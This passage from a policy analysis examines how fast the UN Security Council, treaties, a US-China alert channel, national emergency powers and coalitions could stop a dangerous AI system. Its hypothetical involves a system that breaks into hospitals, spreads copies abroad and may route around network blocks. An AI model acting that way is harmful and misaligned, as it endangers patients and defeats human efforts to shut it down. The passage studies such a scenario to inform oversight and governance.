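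If the developer were slow to report the emergency, less time would be left to respond. SB 53, a California law of 2025, gave large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that did not recognize the danger as imminent could lawfully wait for most of the three weeks before reporting it.

The next table applies the Council's past decision and deployment times to the example. These times already include any time governments spent establishing the facts, so the last column may count some of it twice. But an AI system's behaviour is harder to verify than an invasion, so some extra time for verification seems justified.

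| Precedent | Decision time | Deployment time | Measure begins, no extra time | Measure begins, 7 days added for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea 1950: military help | 2 | 0 | Day 2 | Day 9 |
| Iraq 1990: trade embargo | 4 | Binding at once | Day 4 | Day 11 |
| East Timor 1999: multinational force | 11 | 5 | Day 16 | Day 23 |
| Counter-terrorism 2001: duties for all states | 17 | Binding at once | Day 17 | Day 24 |
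| Libya 2011: air strikes | 30 | 2 | Day 32 | Day 39 |
| Syria 2013: removal of chemical weapons | 37 | 4 | Day 41 | Day 48 |
| Rwanda 1994: French-led force | 77 | 0 | Day 77 | Day 84 |

With seven days added, only Korea and the Iraq embargo would meet the deadline. But the United States had already decided to fight in Korea, and the embargo did not get Iraq out of Kuwait.

If the host is the United States, faster procedures would not help, because it would veto the resolution. Other members could put the matter on the agenda over American objections, but at the pace of the response to the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the vote and the veto would come on day 8. The General Assembly could call for a shutdown by day 13, leaving eight days to carry it out, but the United States could ignore the call.

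The American government could, however, stop the system itself. It might need new legal powers, but it would not need foreign troops or inspectors. Attacks on hospitals would give it a strong reason to act, especially if some of the patients were American. It might still hesitate if a shutdown would deprive a leading company of its best system while a Chinese rival kept working. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

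If China is the host, the same veto applies, but the dispute over evidence would probably start earlier and be harder to settle. The accusation might rest on American intelligence that Washington would not want to publish. China could answer that someone else had rented the servers, or that the United States wanted to cripple a competitor. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has already called Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". Officials in Beijing who had heard such accusations before might dismiss a real warning.

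China could veto Security Council action even if a technical report were conclusive. Other governments would be unlikely to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, so they would have to persuade Chinese leaders that the system threatened China too.

A host country without a veto would be easier to deal with if no permanent member protected it. Under Article 41, the Council could order states to cut communications with the host, which might slow the system's spread but would not affect copies already abroad. At the pace of the 1990 embargo, that order would come on day 11. Cable and satellite operators would still have to carry it out, and hospitals and businesses in the host country would also lose their connections.

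The Council could also authorize force. If it moved as fast as it did for East Timor, troops would arrive on day 23, two days late, and East Timor was an easier case because Indonesia had consented. A single air strike takes less preparation than deploying troops, so a willing state with aircraft nearby might meet the deadline. But all five permanent members would have to let the resolution pass within about two weeks of the first alarm, based on evidence from a new kind of investigation. If Russia or China protected the host, as Russia protected Assad, the resolution would fail, just as it would if the host were a permanent member.

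If the host government were willing to act but lacked the means, it could invite specialists without going through the Council. The specialists could be working within days if it knew whom to call.

### Treaties agreed in advance

At the September meeting, Amodei proposed that governments start with narrow agreements all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways to assess the most advanced systems and verify one another's promises. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger, published a much more restrictive draft treaty. It would limit the computing power used to train new systems, require monitoring of large groups of AI chips, and allow members to take protective action against violators.

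Such a treaty could save time by settling disputes before an emergency. Members would agree what counts as a dangerous incident, specify the measures that would follow one, such as a temporary shutdown, and give inspectors a right of entry. In the worked example, inspectors who already knew the data centre might need two days to establish the facts instead of seven.

The countries that matter most might not join such a treaty, or might join and then block an inspection. Consent given in advance does not always last. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows it to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, but Burundi refused to admit it, and African leaders dropped the plan about six weeks later. A treaty also cannot override the UN Charter, so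 lawyers would dispute any clause allowing members to attack a state that had withdrawn its consent.

Supporters can reply that inspections are useful even if nobody can enforce them. A government that expels inspectors on day 2 has at least given others a warning, although governments sometimes keep inspectors out to protect military or commercial secrets. The permanent members have also given up a future veto before, when they accepted the automatic return of sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal. But that deal restrained Iran, and an AI treaty would also have to restrain the United States and China, two of the permanent members.

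### Direct alerts between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have moved faster on a direct channel than anyone has on a treaty. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials proposed the system on Sunday 20 September 2026 and kept the dispute over chip exports out of the talks. By the following weekend, both governments had announced that they would set one up. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from each side. The White House calls the system a channel for "SI incidents" because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

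In the worked example, an alert sent through the channel on day 1 could reach the one government able to stop the system before a public accusation made it harder for that government to back down. Neither side would have to prove its case to the thirteen other Council members. The channel could also prevent a second emergency if one country mistook an attack by an AI system for one ordered by the other country's government.

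But neither country has promised to do anything after receiving an alert. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A channel also works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

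A leader may be more willing to answer when the danger threatens their own country. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December. By then, the two governments could assign named staff to the channel, agree on a list of incidents to report and perhaps set a deadline for replying. These steps would be modest, but in two of the example's three runs, only the host's own government can realistically stop the system.

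### National emergency powers

A government that wants to stop a system on its own territory needs a law that lets it do so quickly. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. That power controls what companies may offer in Europe but gives the Commission no authority over a server in Texas or Shenzhen.

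A national law could go further, authorizing officials to order a temporary shutdown, preserve the records and bring in outside experts. In the example, a host country with such a law could act before other governments had finished drafting a resolution. Neither Russia's preference for national controls nor America's dislike of global governance would be an obstacle.

Such powers would help little if the government were the developer or shared the company's reasons for continuing. Officials could also abuse them to silence a critic or favour a competitor. Courts could review each order within days, and the order could lapse unless the government produced evidence. That would limit abuse, but it could not make an unwilling government act.

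Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He also asked for fast, accurate incident reports and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Delangue wanted to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what their agents did. These would help officials decide whether to use emergency powers and help other countries check the result. Companies might object that full traces reveal customers' data or show attackers how to repeat a break-in, so they might have to share them first with a small group of investigators.

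### Coalitions

States that cannot get a resolution could act together on their own territory. They could block traffic from the dangerous system, have their cloud companies close the developer's accounts, and stop chip sales to the developer. The sanctions on Russia in 2022 show that a prepared coalition can take major economic steps within four days.

However, cutting off the supply of chips works slowly because chips already installed keep running. In November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Such limits may slow the development of new systems over months or years, but by day 21 they would not have stopped a system already running in a Chinese data centre. Blocking the system's connections might help sooner, though a system able to break into hospitals might find other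 routes.

Using force without the Council would be faster only if the attackers had already agreed among themselves. NATO's members took more than two months to agree over Kosovo. An attack on a nuclear-armed host country could cause a worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent. A coalition could still prepare lawful measures, such as lists of network addresses to block and teams of specialists ready to travel, so that it would have less to argue about on day 0.

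### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes all five permanent members. The compact would cover human oversight, beneficial uses, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents.

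The G20 has no formal veto like the Council's, but it normally works by consensus, so the United States could still block anything it regarded as global governance. The proposal also does not specify who would shut down a dangerous system if its host refused, so it would help little in the worked example once the evidence was available.

Independent checks and a common duty to disclose incidents could help more in the first week. The checks would give outsiders some knowledge of a system before something went wrong, and the duty to disclose would bring incidents to light sooner. Bengio asked the Council for much the same thing, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Britain might make more progress by separating the reporting rules from the broader principles, since the United States and China have already agreed to report serious incidents to each other.

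### The risk of a false alarm

A faster response is dangerous if the alarm is false. Suppose a real AI emergency happens once in ten years, and twice a year governments receive an equally frightening report that turns out to be false. Over the decade they would get 21 alarms, 20 of them false. The real figures are unknown, but even a fairly reliable warning system can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare.

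Whether that is acceptable depends on the response. Shutting down one system for three days after each alarm would take it offline for 63 days over the decade, which might be reasonable if it stopped the real emergency. Bombing a data centre each time would mean twenty needless attacks, any of which could start a war. Any automatic trigger should therefore lead only to measures that governments can quickly reverse, and force should require separate evidence and a separate decision.

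A temporary shutdown could also kill people if a hospital network or an air traffic system depended on the AI. A government might invent an emergency to hold back a foreign competitor. An agreement could require the accusing state to show its evidence to independent specialists during the pause. Three days might be too short for them to reach a firm conclusion, but they could often tell whether the claim was plausible enough to justify another three days.

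The American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 show why the Council should not save time by dropping its demand for evidence. Defenders of the veto have a stronger case in an AI emergency than over aid convoys, because outsiders may find it very hard to judge what an AI system will do. But a permanent member could veto action against its own system just as easily if the system were dangerous as if it were harmless.

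### How far the comparison with war and genocide holds

An AI emergency could need a much smaller intervention than Rwanda did. Dallaire wanted 5,000 troops to protect civilians across the country, but a willing host government might need only a few engineers to disconnect a data centre. Large AI systems need a lot of electricity and specialized chips, so investigators know what kind of building to look for. Digital records may also show what a system did, if nobody has altered them.

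The host government also has more reason to cooperate than Rwanda's, which was organizing the killing. A government that loses control of an AI system may be the first to be harmed, and protecting itself would also protect its neighbours. This argument is weaker if people are deliberately using the system to cause harm, or if leaders believe they still control it.

The United States and China might repeat the quarrel over blame that delayed the COVID-19 resolution, since each has a leading AI industry to protect and an interest in embarrassing the other. Unlike a virus, an AI system may be a valuable commercial or military asset until it becomes dangerous, so its owners could lose a great deal by reporting a problem early.

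The Council may also have to act before it can see any serious harm. By the time it voted on Rwanda, Kuwait or Ebola, people were already dying or an army had crossed a border. In the worked example, the system has broken into hospitals but may not yet have killed anyone, and the case for stopping it rests on a prediction about day 21. The Council has acted on predictions before, but never on one about the behaviour of an AI system that its developers might not understand.

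Another difference is that an AI system can be copied. An army can withdraw and a government can hand over its chemical weapons, but nobody can be sure that every copy of an AI system is gone. A resolution adopted on day 23 might close the original data centre without stopping the system. In Syria, the chemical stockpile stayed where it was during the month before the Council voted, and inspectors could still remove most of it.

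The United States and China are the two leading developers of AI, so the system most likely to cause an emergency may belong to a country that can veto the Security Council's response. Russia could also veto a response when it invaded Ukraine, but other governments could still arm Ukraine. They could do less about an AI system in an American or Chinese data centre. They could defend their own networks and try to persuade the host government to turn the system off.
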